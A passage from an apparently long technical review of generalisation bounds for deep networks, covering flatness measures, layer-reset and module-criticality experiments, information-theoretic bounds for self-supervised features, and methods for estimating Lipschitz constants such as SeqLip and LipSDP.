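All these networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the sharper ones had a larger generalisation gap. When Han and colleagues removed the reward, the measured value for the ResNet fell to 1.9 and accuracy returned to about 78%. They conclude that flatness is necessary for generalisation.

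However, the first two values are within 2% of the maximum. A network can reach that level only if its head is as large as the cap allows and the formula's probabilities, which Han and colleagues softened during training, are almost equal for all classes. Its margins must then be small compared with the weights of its head. Margin bounds would also predict poor generalisation for such a network, so the experiment can't be used to tell whether sharpness or small margins harmed generalisation. The recovery is hard to interpret too, because Han and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and added weight decay when they removed the reward.

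One of Han and colleagues' runs is evidence against the claim that flatness is necessary. With a reward ten times weaker, $\kappa$ stayed high but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. They acknowledge that a network can settle in a sharp minimum without losing much accuracy, and in their discussion they use the more cautious phrase "potentially necessary".

They also prove that collapse leads to flatness under cross-entropy loss, and the proof is consistent with the formula for $\kappa$. Once the features have collapsed, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up the head, which makes the predictions certain and drives $\kappa$ towards zero. A network can have perfectly collapsed features and still be sharp, because collapse depends only on the extractor while $\kappa$ also depends on the size of the head.

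### Returning layers to their initial weights

Relative flatness measures one layer at a time, usually the last. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) compared all the layers. After training, they reset one layer to its initial random weights, left the others unchanged and measured the test error without further training.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer to its initial weights badly hurt accuracy, but resetting any later layer did little harm. VGG networks on CIFAR-10 also had sensitive early layers and robust late ones. In ResNets the sensitive layers were spread out, mostly near the start of each stage, where the image shrinks and the number of channels grows. The table excludes the first residual block of each stage. It gives the average test error after resetting one of the remaining blocks, and its last column gives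 the error when Zhang and colleagues kept all the remaining blocks at their initial weights throughout training.

| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset | Blocks never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% |

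Layers mattered more when the network was smaller or the task harder. Distance from initialisation didn't indicate which layers were sensitive, so movement in a layer can greatly increase a norm-based bound while hardly affecting the predictions.

In the ResNets, resetting the head, the final linear layer, to its initial weights did little harm, but replacing them with a fresh random draw ruined the predictions. The extractor had evidently learned features that suited the head's initial weights. If a PAC-Bayes bound measures complexity relative to the initial weights, such a head could add almost nothing to the bound, and nearly all of the complexity term would come from a few layers of the extractor.

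When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually robust layers of a ResNet-152 together, the network performed much worse, though they could reset about half of its layers by choosing them better. The effect of resetting many layers at once may also explain why resetting the tunnel did so much damage in the experiments of Masarczyk and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bound needn't count the weights in layers that can stay at their random initial values, if we choose those layers before seeing the data. But at 8 bits per weight and with 50,000 examples, the finite bound is vacuous unless all but about 18,000 of the 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 can keep their initial values.

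### Module criticality

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turn the experiment into a complexity measure with a value for every module, meaning a linear or convolutional layer. They move module $j$ only part of the way back, to a point that keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its movement, and add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The module's criticality is

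$$\mu_j=\min_{\alpha,\sigma}\frac{\alpha^2d_j^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where the minimum covers all values of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 that keep the average training error at or below a chosen level $\epsilon$. A module has low criticality if a wide valley of low error leads from its trained weights back towards its initial ones.

Suppose two modules have both moved a distance of 20 from their initial weights. The first keeps a low error at $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, so its criticality is at most 400. If the second keeps a low error only at $\alpha=1$ and with $\sigma$ no larger than 0.05, its criticality is 160,000. The PAC-Bayes bound contains, under a square root, a quarter of the total criticality divided by roughly the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, the first module alone would contribute about 0.04 and the second alone about 0.89.

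Chatterji and colleagues found one clearly critical module in the second stage of a ResNet-18, while resetting most others had little effect. The pattern persisted when they changed the optimiser and the initialisation method. They could not distinguish critical modules from the rest by the singular values of the weight matrices or by the matrices' distance from initialisation. They also report that total criticality ranks architectures by generalisation better than earlier measures.

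The total differs from the quantity in their bound because it comes from testing one module at a time, whereas the bound requires all modules to move back and receive noise together. Joint resets do far more damage than single ones, so the sum of separate criticalities can be too optimistic. The theorem also concerns the noisy network. To apply it to the original, Chatterji and colleagues assume that moving the weights back and adding noise never improves the test error, which is plausible but unproven.

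These results suggest that complexity is spread unevenly across the extractor. Most of its layers may need little information from the data, while one or two need a great deal. A bound can still use a single complexity value for the whole extractor, but moving the split between extractor and head past one critical module could shift much of the measured complexity from one part to the other.

### Curvature and distance in fine-tuning

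In fine-tuning, the pretrained weights can serve as the reference, so $d_j$ is the distance that layer $j$ moves from them. Suppose the head moves by 5 and has a trace of 4, while each of 17 extractor layers moves by 0.1 and has a trace of 25. The head then contributes $d\sqrt T = 10$, and the extractor layers together contribute 8.5. If the loss is allowed to rise by 0.05 and there are 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is 0.13. Freezing the extractor would lower it to 0.07, if the training loss stayed the same.

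Ju, Li and Zhang prove PAC-Bayes bounds of this type for several fine-tuning methods in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022). They combine distance from the pretrained weights with the Hessian, and report that the combined measure tracked the generalisation error of fine-tuned networks. The same argument covers ordinary supervised training, and they later extended it to graph neural networks.

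Their theorems require twice-differentiable activations, which excludes the ReLU. This restriction affects the extractor more than the head. Cross-entropy is a smooth function of a linear head's weights whatever activations come before it, but the slope of the loss with respect to an extractor's weights can jump where a ReLU switches on or off. Second derivatives on either side of that point don't measure the jump.

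The condition that the training loss stays the same also matters when the extractor is frozen. Taleghani and colleagues adapted a pretrained ResNet-18 to CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and different layers frozen. Freezing the extractor gave the highest relative flatness $\kappa$, about 15,000. They attribute this to large head weights that compensate for unsuitable features. By the formula for $\kappa$, uncertain predictions would also raise it. Across these runs, $\kappa$ had a rank correlation of $-0.68$ with test accuracy. However, a network that fits the training data poorly can have low test accuracy even if its generalisation gap is small. The high $\kappa$ may simply mean that the head couldn't fit the task with the frozen features.

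## Bounds that charge only the head or only the extractor

An extractor trained on other data adds nothing to a bound. Two results leave one part of the network out of the bound even when both parts have learned from the same images. *For Self-Supervised Learning, Rationality Implies Generalization, Provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) bounds one part of the generalisation gap, often the largest, using only the complexity of the head. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025) bounds the whole expected gap using a property of the features, regardless of the head.

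### Splitting the gap with label noise

Bansal and colleagues first train the extractor on the images without their labels, for example by contrastive learning. They then freeze it and fit a simple, usually linear, head to the features and labels of the same images. The extractor may have memorised every image, so a bound that assumes independent features doesn't apply to the head.

Their argument compares ordinary training with a run on partly wrong labels. Before fitting the head, replace each label, with probability $\eta$, by one drawn uniformly at random. Score all predictions against the original labels, and let

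- $A$ be the accuracy on the training images after ordinary training,
- $A_\eta$ be the accuracy on the training images after training with noisy labels,
- $A_{\rm wrong}$ be the accuracy in the same noisy run on only those images that received a wrong label, and
- $A_{\rm test}$ be the accuracy on new images after ordinary training.

Adding and subtracting the two middle quantities gives

$$A-A_{\rm test}=\underbrace{A-A_\eta}_{\text{robustness}}+\underbrace{A_\eta-A_{\rm wrong}}_{\text{memorisation}}+\underbrace{A_{\rm wrong}-A_{\rm test}}_{\text{rationality}}.$$

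Counting negative differences as zero turns this identity into an upper bound. The robustness gap is how much the noise lowers training accuracy. The memorisation gap is large if the head reproduces the wrong labels it was given. The rationality gap is positive if a wrong label for an image leads to a better prediction than no label, which would be odd for a learning method.

With 5% noise, the four accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a contrastive method, were 93.97%, 93.75%, 92.97% and 92.00%. The gap of 1.97 points splits into 0.22 for robustness, 0.78 for memorisation and 0.97 for rationality. The head still predicted the original class for 93% of the images with a wrong label.

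### Why the extractor drops out of the memorisation gap

To bound the memorisation gap, pick one of the $n$ training images at random and number the $K$ classes from 0 to $K-1$. Let $N$ be the noisy label minus the true label and $\Delta$ the prediction minus the true label, both modulo $K$. The complexity of the head is

$$C=n\,I(\Delta;N).$$

Here $I(\Delta;N)$ is the mutual information, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It measures how much the predictions reveal about the noise. The theorem is

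$$\text{memorisation gap}\le\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses two events, that the prediction is correct and that the label is wrong. The first depends only on $\Delta$ and the second only on $N$, so their mutual information is at most $C/n$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that both happen differs from the product of their probabilities by at most $\sqrt{C/(2n)}$. Dividing by the probability of a wrong label bounds the difference between $A_\eta$ and $A_{\rm wrong}$. Bansal and colleagues take that probability to be $\eta$. If the random label can also be the correct one, the probability is only $0.9\,\eta$ for ten classes, and the bound should be 11% larger.

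The extractor doesn't appear in the bound because its training ends before the label noise is drawn. Its features are the same for every draw, so information about the noise can reach the predictions only through the head. This argument fails for ordinary supervised training, where the extractor is also trained on the noisy labels. A network that fits all its noisy labels has a memorisation gap close to 1.

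Bansal and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the description length of the head, but the bound is of little use when that length is substituted for $C$. Pinsker's inequality requires $C$ in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). With 50,000 images and $\eta=0.05$, $C$ can be only 2.5 nats, or 3.6 bits, for a bound of ten percentage points. The head of ResNet-20 has 650 numbers, which at 8 bits each take 3,604 nats to describe and give a bound of 380 percentage points. In general, substituting the description length gives the finite bound for a frozen extractor divided by $\eta$, which is 20 times larger at 5% noise.

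The useful results therefore depend on measuring $C$ directly. Bansal and colleagues refit the head 20 times on CIFAR-10, each time with new noise, and estimated the mutual information from the predictions. For the SimCLR network, the published bound of 15.75 points corresponds to about 6.2 nats. The head has 20,490 parameters, but its predictions contain very little information about which labels are wrong.

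### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives selected results in percentage points. MoCo v2 and AMDIM are also contrastive methods. "Augmented" means the head was fitted to ten altered copies of each image.

| Data and extractor | Augmented | Gap | Robustness | Memorisation | Rationality | Bound on memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR, ResNet-50 | no | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 15.8 |
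| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | no | 1.43 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.03 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM, own design | no | 6.68 | 2.08 | 5.69 | 0.00 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM, own design | yes | 4.43 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 3.39 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM, ResNet-101 | no | 12.46 | 1.22 | 14.26 | 0.00 | 100 |
| ImageNet, SimCLR v2, ResNet-101 | yes | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 47.9 |

On CIFAR-10 the theorem's bound is often informative, although it is at least 10 times the measured memorisation gap in most of these rows. On ImageNet it is about 60 times the gap. Bansal and colleagues evaluated the theorem for only two ImageNet networks, because the estimate needs many refits on about 12 million augmented images. When they fitted heads to entirely random CIFAR-10 labels, three heads on self-supervised features reached training accuracies of only about 15% to 25%, whereas networks trained end to end can reach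 100%.

However, the rationality gap depends on the test accuracy, and anyone who knows the test accuracy already knows the generalisation gap. The full bound therefore can't be computed from training data and is only a conditional guarantee. If the rationality gap is at most one point, for example, the other two terms limit the rest of the generalisation gap. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that small rationality gaps are common. On ImageNet they measured rationality gaps between 0 and 3.0 points without augmentation and up to 5.5 points with it.

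They also prove that a method with a large rationality gap is not making the best use of its data, because its accuracy can be improved. The improved procedure classifies a new image by putting it into the training set in place of a random training image, giving it a random label and running the whole training procedure again. If the training labels are already noisy, the new image is in nearly the same position as a training image with a wrong label. The accuracy of this procedure is therefore at least $A_{\rm wrong}$, up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. However, retraining for every prediction is impractical.

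The theorem requires training and test images to have the same distribution, which augmentation prevents. In the AMDIM rows, augmentation reduced the theorem's bound on memorisation from 70.5 to 10.3 points. But the rationality gap, whose size has to be assumed, rose from zero to 3.39 points, about three quarters of the remaining generalisation gap.

### Charging for the information in the features

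Bounds with no term for the head start from the information bottleneck idea that good features keep what predicts the label and discard the rest of the image. If $Z=\varphi(X)$ denotes the features of a random image $X$ with label $Y$, the conditional mutual information $I(X;Z|Y)$ measures how much the features reveal about the image beyond its class. It is zero if they reveal only the class, and 3 bits if they also reveal which of eight equally common poses the object is in.

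Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a bound whose main part is

$$G\,\sqrt{\frac{\big(I(X;Z|Y)+I(\varphi;S)\big)\ln2+c}{n}},$$

with both information terms in bits. The second term, $I(\varphi;S)$, is the information that the trained extractor contains about the training sample. An earlier conjecture left it out, and a counterexample with an extractor that overfits the sample showed that something like it is necessary.

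The proof has two steps. For a fixed extractor, almost all feature vectors belong to a typical set with roughly $2^{I(X;Z|Y)}$ members for each class. If each member's frequency in the sample is close to its probability, every head has a small generalisation gap, whatever its complexity. For a learned extractor, a union bound covers the roughly $2^{I(\varphi;S)}$ extractors that training is likely to return.

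The multiplier $G$ is a weak point. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that it stays bounded, up to logarithms, as $n$ grows. But Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, point out that $G$ has one component for each typical feature vector and may grow in proportion to the number of these vectors. For example, suppose there are 2.5 billion equally likely images with arbitrary labels from two equally common classes, and a fixed extractor outputs each image unchanged. The features then carry about 30 bits beyond the class, and with 50,000 examples the square root is only 0.02. Yet a head that stores the training labels has no training error and is wrong on about half of all new images. The multiplier must therefore be at least about 25, and its limit for very large samples does not help at this sample size.

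A second objection concerns deterministic extractors, which include most trained networks. If the inputs are continuous and the extractor is invertible, the mutual information is infinite. On a computer it is finite, but it can still be as large as the information in the image. It also ignores how the features are arranged. An invertible map that scrambles neat clusters leaves it unchanged, although a simple head might no longer separate the classes. The term $I(\varphi;S)$ has a similar problem. Sefidgaran and colleagues note that the constant $c$ contains the remaining randomness of the extractor given the sample. This randomness and $I(\varphi;S)$ add up to the full entropy of the extractor, so making the training more random doesn't reduce the sum.

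Kawaguchi and colleagues deal with infinite values by rounding the features to a grid. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of feature distance, grid cells of radius $\epsilon/(L\sqrt n)$ add only $2\epsilon/\sqrt n$ to the bound. But $L$ depends on the head's Lipschitz constant, so the bound still depends on the head, as in the composition rule. Doubling $L$ halves the permitted radius, which can add up to about one bit of information per feature.

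Kawaguchi and colleagues tested how well the sum of $I(X;Z|Y)$ and the information in the weights predicts generalisation. They trained 540 ResNets on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and added noise to the features to obtain finite estimates. The minimum of this sum across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the generalisation gap in the loss, against 0.70 for the minimum of $I(X;Z|Y)$. However, the average of $I(X;Z|Y)$ across layers reached 0.85, so by this comparison the information in the weights added little.

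### Symmetric priors and the description length of features

Sefidgaran and colleagues replace mutual information with a description length that covers the training images and an equal number of fresh ones. Let $P$ be the distribution of all $2n$ feature vectors, given the images and the trained extractor. If the extractor is deterministic, $P$ puts all its mass on one list of features. A symmetric prior $Q$ is a distribution over such lists that stays the same when any two images with the same label exchange their features. It may depend on the images, the labels and the extractor. The description length is

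$$M=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q).$$

Suppose there is one training image and one fresh image, both of cats. If a deterministic extractor gives them different features, a symmetric prior must assign the same probability to both orders of those features, so $M$ is at least one bit. $M$ can be zero if the features are equal.

To state the 2025 theorem, let $H(a)=-a\log_2a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ and

$$D(a,b)=2H\Big(\frac{a+b}2\Big)-H(a)-H(b).$$

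This function is zero if $a=b$ and at most 2. With $M$ in bits, $\hat L$ for the training error, $L'$ for the error on the fresh images and $n\ge10$,

$$\mathbb E\,D(L',\hat L)\le\frac{M+\log_2n}{n}+r.$$

The correction $r$ allows for chance differences between the class frequencies of the two samples. Since $D(a,b)\ge(a-b)^2$, the expected gap is at most about $\sqrt{M/n}$. If the training error is zero, the bound improves to about $M/n$ because $D(a,0)\ge a$.

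The bound has no term for the head's complexity because a prediction depends on the image only through its features. Suppose we fix the trained network and both samples, then swap the features of a training image and a fresh image of the same class. This also swaps their predictions and, since the labels agree, any errors. Under a symmetric prior, each class's errors are therefore split at random between the two samples, so a large difference between the two error rates is unlikely, whatever the head. The description length accounts for replacing the true distribution $P$ with the symmetric one.

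Sefidgaran and colleagues' 2024 bound on the expected gap was

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2M+K+2}{n}}$$

with $M$ in nats. Their later papers quote it without the leading 2, although the 2024 version for individual samples also leads to that factor. Suppose we want to guarantee an error of 10% with 50,000 training images and no training error. The 2024 bound allows a description length of about 80 bits. The 2025 bound allows about 3,200, if the ten classes are equally common. This figure includes a correction $r$ of about 0.04, which is hardly negligible when $D(0.1,0)$ is 0.104, although Sefidgaran and colleagues describe $r$ as negligible in practice.

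But 3,200 bits is very little for 100,000 images. Suppose an extractor outputs the class and one extra bit, such as whether the object faces left or right, and half the images in each class face left. The two samples together contain 10,000 images per class. A symmetric prior must give the same probability to all $\binom{10000}{5000}$ arrangements of the extra bits within a class, so encoding one arrangement takes about 9,993 bits. For ten classes, $M/n$ is about 2 and the bound is vacuous. An extractor could stay within 3,200 bits only if no more than about one image in 300 differed from the usual features of its class.

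The bound has to be this strict because it covers every head. If the left–right bit instead marked the training images, the description length would be the same, but a head could give the right class for every marked image and a wrong class for all others, a generalisation gap of 100%. A bound that uses no information about the head can't be small for the first extractor and large for the second.

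The calculation also weakens the case against mutual information. For a deterministic extractor with finitely many possible outputs, the smallest possible $M/n$ approaches $2I(X;Z|Y)$ as $n$ grows, so it doesn't vanish either. Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that description length reflects a model's simplicity, and they illustrate this with a single-threshold classifier. That example belongs to their separate bound for predicted labels, where each image moves together with its prediction. In the bound for features, the images stay in place, so the argument doesn't carry over.

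A lossy version avoids infinite values for continuous features. It computes $M$ for a simplified extractor and adds the amount $\epsilon$ by which the simplification changes the expected gap. If the head ignores the left–right bit, the simplified extractor can drop it without increasing $\epsilon$. If the head relies on the bit, dropping it may make $\epsilon$ large. The guarantee therefore depends on the head, as it does with rounding.

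### Regression and image reconstruction

The same approach works for tasks without classes. Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi (2025), in *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring*, prove a version for regression with squared error. If the squared distance between any two targets is at most $R$, the expected gap is at most

$$R\sqrt{\frac{8M}{n}}+R\sqrt{\frac2n}.$$

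The prior must now stay the same under every exchange of features, because there are no labels to restrict the exchanges. The theorem allows continuous features and several extractors that each receive a different view of the input.

Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, study networks that compress an image to one of a fixed number of learned codes, then reconstruct it with a decoder. The decoder is the head, and it can be as large as the extractor. Their bound on the reconstruction gap again depends on the extractor and the codes but not on the decoder. In their MNIST experiments, adding blocks of about 74,000 parameters each to the decoder hardly changed the gap. They stress that the decoder must still be good enough to fit the training data, and that their main bound is hard to compute.

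They also state a version that measures only the covering number of the extractors. As stated, this version lacks a term for the codes. If a single extractor outputs the image unchanged, every training image is stored as a code, and the decoder outputs the code, then reconstruction is almost perfect on the training images, but each new image turns into its nearest neighbour among them. The gap can therefore be large, yet the bound still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ because the covering number of a single extractor is 1. A valid bound of this kind must include a term for the codes or limit their number.

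### The Gaussian-mixture regulariser

Sefidgaran and colleagues turn the description length into a training penalty. Their extractor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each image, and the features are a random draw from it. The prior for class $c$ is a mixture of Gaussians $Q_{c,1},Q_{c,2},\dots$ with weights $\alpha_{c,m}$. In its simplest form, the penalty for a batch of images is

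$$-\sum_i\ln\sum_m\alpha_{y_i,m}\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|Q_{y_i,m})},$$

where $P_i$ is the Gaussian for image $i$. It is small if every image lies close to some component for its class. For example, an image with divergences of 2 and 5 from two equally weighted components has a penalty of 2.64, and the nearer component accounts for 95% of the inner sum.

These shares also determine how the prior changes during training. After each batch, every component moves partway towards the average of the images in its class, with each image weighted by the component's share in it. Meanwhile, the extractor moves the images towards the components, so the features of a class gather in a few clusters.

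The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) uses one standard Gaussian as the prior for all classes, and the class-dependent version comes from the 2024 paper.

| Extractor and data | No penalty | VIB | Class-dependent VIB | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
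| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

The mixture gave the best result each time, with gains of 2.4 to 6.9 points over no penalty. The comparison somewhat favours all three penalties, because the table reports the best test accuracy over different penalty strengths. The baselines are also weak compared with the ResNet-18 that Göring and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which classified about 95% of the test images correctly.

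The penalty is also only loosely connected to the theorem. It covers only the training images, because new ones aren't available during training. An extractor that clusters the training images but maps new images elsewhere would have a low penalty and a large description length. If each class has its own prior, the best prior is the average of the Gaussians in that class. The penalty per image then equals an estimate of $I(X;Z|Y)$, which also appears in the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues. The gains may therefore come from a better prior for an information bottleneck rather than from a different measure of complexity.

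### Why the two results don't conflict

Bansal and colleagues give an example that tests both approaches. It starts with good features learned without labels and, as with the memorising extractor, replaces them with zeros for every new image. A linear head on these features might be right on 94% of the training images and 10% of new ones. The training features are unchanged, so the memorisation gap stays small, perhaps one point. Almost all of the 84-point gap is in the rationality term, which the theorem doesn't bound.

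In the approach of Sefidgaran and colleagues, the same failure appears in the description length. Half the features in each class are zero and half are not, so $M$ is at least as large as it is for the left–right bit, and the bound is vacuous. The two results are compatible because both account for a bad extractor, the first through an assumption and the second through $M$.

In the opposite case, the extractor outputs the pixels unchanged and the head memorises the labels, including the noisy ones. The memorisation gap is then close to 1, and the description length is over a million bits because no two images have the same features. Replacing the head with a simple linear one may make the gap small, but the description length stays just as large. The lossless bound of Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore can't reflect the improvement, unlike the bound of Bansal and colleagues.

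The first result needs an extractor trained without labels, a head that barely responds to label noise, and a small rationality gap. The second allows labels in both stages and any head, but requires features to be nearly identical within each class, on both training and fresh images. Both also depend on data that training doesn't provide, because the rationality gap includes the test accuracy and the description length requires $n$ fresh labelled images. With 50,000 such images, one could measure the error rate directly to within about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

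## Estimating the measures and testing them on trained networks

Other measures need only the trained weights and the training data, not fresh labelled images, but they can still be hard to compute, almost entirely because of the extractor. A laptop can compute the Lipschitz constant of a linear head and the curvature of the loss in seconds. But nobody has an efficient way to compute a deep extractor's Lipschitz constant exactly, and common estimates can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

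### The Lipschitz constant of a linear head

The Lipschitz constant of a linear head is the largest singular value of its weight matrix $W$, which the power method finds. The method starts with a random vector $v$, then repeatedly replaces it with $W^\top Wv$ and scales the result to length 1. Each round turns $v$ towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. If the second-largest singular value is 90% of the largest, the components of $v$ in all other directions shrink by at least 19% per round relative to the component in that direction, and after 50 rounds they have almost vanished. For the head of a ResNet-18 with ten classes, a round takes about 10,000 multiplications.

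Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, extend the method to convolutions, whose full matrices are often too large to write down. They use the fact that $W^\top Wv$ is the gradient of $\frac12\|Wv\|^2$, which standard software computes automatically. A single layer of the extractor can therefore be measured too, but several layers connected by ReLUs are harder to measure.

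### Why the exact constant of an extractor is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear wherever no ReLU switches. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,3x_1)+\max(0,\,-2x_1+x_2).$$

Where only the first ReLU is on, the slope is $(3,0)$, with length 3. Where only the second is on, the slope is $(-2,1)$, with length 2.24. Where both are on, the slopes sum to $(1,1)$, with length 1.41. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these lengths, 3, while the product of spectral norms is 5.16.

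With more ReLUs, the task is to find the subset of vectors with the longest sum. For 512 ReLUs there can be $2^{512}$ subsets, about $10^{154}$. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In their proof, the squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the on-off pattern, and maximising such functions over a cube is known to be NP-hard.

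Approximating a network's Lipschitz constant within a constant factor is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, review this result and extend it to cases with few inputs. The obvious method lists every linear region and takes the steepest slope. For a network with $\ell$ layers, $d$ inputs and at most $n$ units per hidden layer, this takes time of order $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, ignoring smaller factors. This is infeasible for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs. The hardness results cover only the worst case, so trained networks could still be easier.

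### The product of norms and the steepest sampled slope

In practice, people bound the Lipschitz constant from above by the product of spectral norms and from below by the largest slope at a set of sample points. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on two-dimensional data, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. Their SeqLip method improves the upper bound by taking into account the ReLUs between each pair of neighbouring layers.

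| Layers | Steepest slope at data points | Grid search | SeqLip | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 21 | 33 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 73 | 134 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The slope at the data points was too small by a factor of at most 1.7. The product was too large by a factor of 5 with four layers and by a factor of more than 1,000 with ten layers.

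The product is exact only if each layer sends its most stretched direction into the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLUs can improve this alignment, but if the two directions are random and the layers are wide, even the best on–off pattern achieves an overlap of only $1/\pi$. In the extreme case where each layer stretches only one direction appreciably, the product is therefore too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for each set of ReLUs, or $\pi^{17}$ (nearly 300 million) for 18 layers. Real layers stretch many directions, so the correction is usually smaller. For AlexNet, SeqLip reduced the bound only from 36 million to 5.5 million.

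The gap is far wider in larger networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope in a sample of 200,000 images. The product was already about $10^{27}$ before training.

They argue that, for realistic inputs, the sampled slope is much closer to the true maximum than the product is. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, the steepest slope at the training points was 136, a dense search found 144, and the product was 389. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and blended them with one another, which raised the slopes by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about typical inputs, but it doesn't make the sampled slope a guarantee, because the network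 may be steeper between the samples.

The two estimates can also grow by different factors during training. In a dense network with 65,536 units in its hidden layer, training multiplied the sampled slope by 40 and the product by 10. Vision transformers have no finite product, because attention multiplies functions of the input by one another, so Khromov and Singh could report only sampled slopes for them.

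Sampling also takes a lot of computation. For one ImageNet image, the Jacobian of a ResNet-50 has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing it for all 1.2 million training images would take nearly as much computation as training the network. The power method can find the norm of a Jacobian without writing out the matrix, which should reduce the computation considerably.

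If the network is cut just before its last layer, the head's factor in the product is exact, and all the uncertainty comes from the extractor. Of the two Lipschitz constants, the composition rule uses only the head's, which is easy to compute when the head is linear. If VGG-16 is cut before its three dense layers, or OPT-125M after layer 10, the head's constant becomes hard to compute, like the extractor's.

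### Semidefinite programming

A third approach gives valid upper limits that are tighter than the product. It compares two inputs and uses one fact about every ReLU. If the input of a ReLU changes by $\Delta v$, its output changes by some amount $\Delta z$ between 0 and $\Delta v$, so $\Delta z(\Delta v-\Delta z)$ is never negative. For the network with two ReLUs, let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ be the changes in its input and output. Multiplying everything out confirms that

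$$\begin{aligned}9\|\Delta x\|^2-(\Delta y)^2={}&2\,\Delta z_1(\Delta v_1-\Delta z_1)+3\,\Delta z_2(\Delta v_2-\Delta z_2)\\&+(3\Delta x_1-\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2+\big(3\Delta x_2-\tfrac12\Delta z_2\big)^2+\tfrac34(\Delta z_2)^2.\end{aligned}$$

No term on the right can be negative, so $|\Delta y|\le3\|\Delta x\|$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 3, which is its exact value.

The proof works with the multipliers 2 and 3. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest constant is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, attributes this method, LipSDP, to Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019. LipSDP doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the smallest constant it can prove is sometimes well above the true one.

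LipSDP treats the whole network as one large matrix, so the computation it needs rises steeply with depth. *ECLipsE* (2024) instead solves a small problem for each layer and passes on a single matrix that summarises the earlier layers. On random networks with 20 layers of 80 units, LipSDP took 303 seconds and ECLipsE took 28. With 30 layers, LipSDP exceeded the 15-minute limit, while ECLipsE handled 100 layers in 157 seconds. ECLipsE-Fast, a version that uses a closed formula, took 0.14 seconds. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) adds that the memory ECLipsE requires doesn't grow with depth.

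Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the product of norms and ECLipsE-Fast each correspond to a particular choice of multipliers in LipSDP. Other simple choices improved on ECLipsE-Fast by 3% to 8% for small networks trained on MNIST and by 9% for a random network with 100 layers of 100 units. Their largest networks had 100 layers of 160 units, whereas each layer in the first stage of a ResNet-20 outputs 16,384 numbers, so width is now a bigger obstacle than depth.

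Even where these methods run, they may not narrow the gap much. On random 50-layer networks, the limit from ECLipsE was 38% of the product with 20 units per layer and 65% with 60. If this trend continues in wider networks, tighter programs won't remove 40 orders of magnitude.

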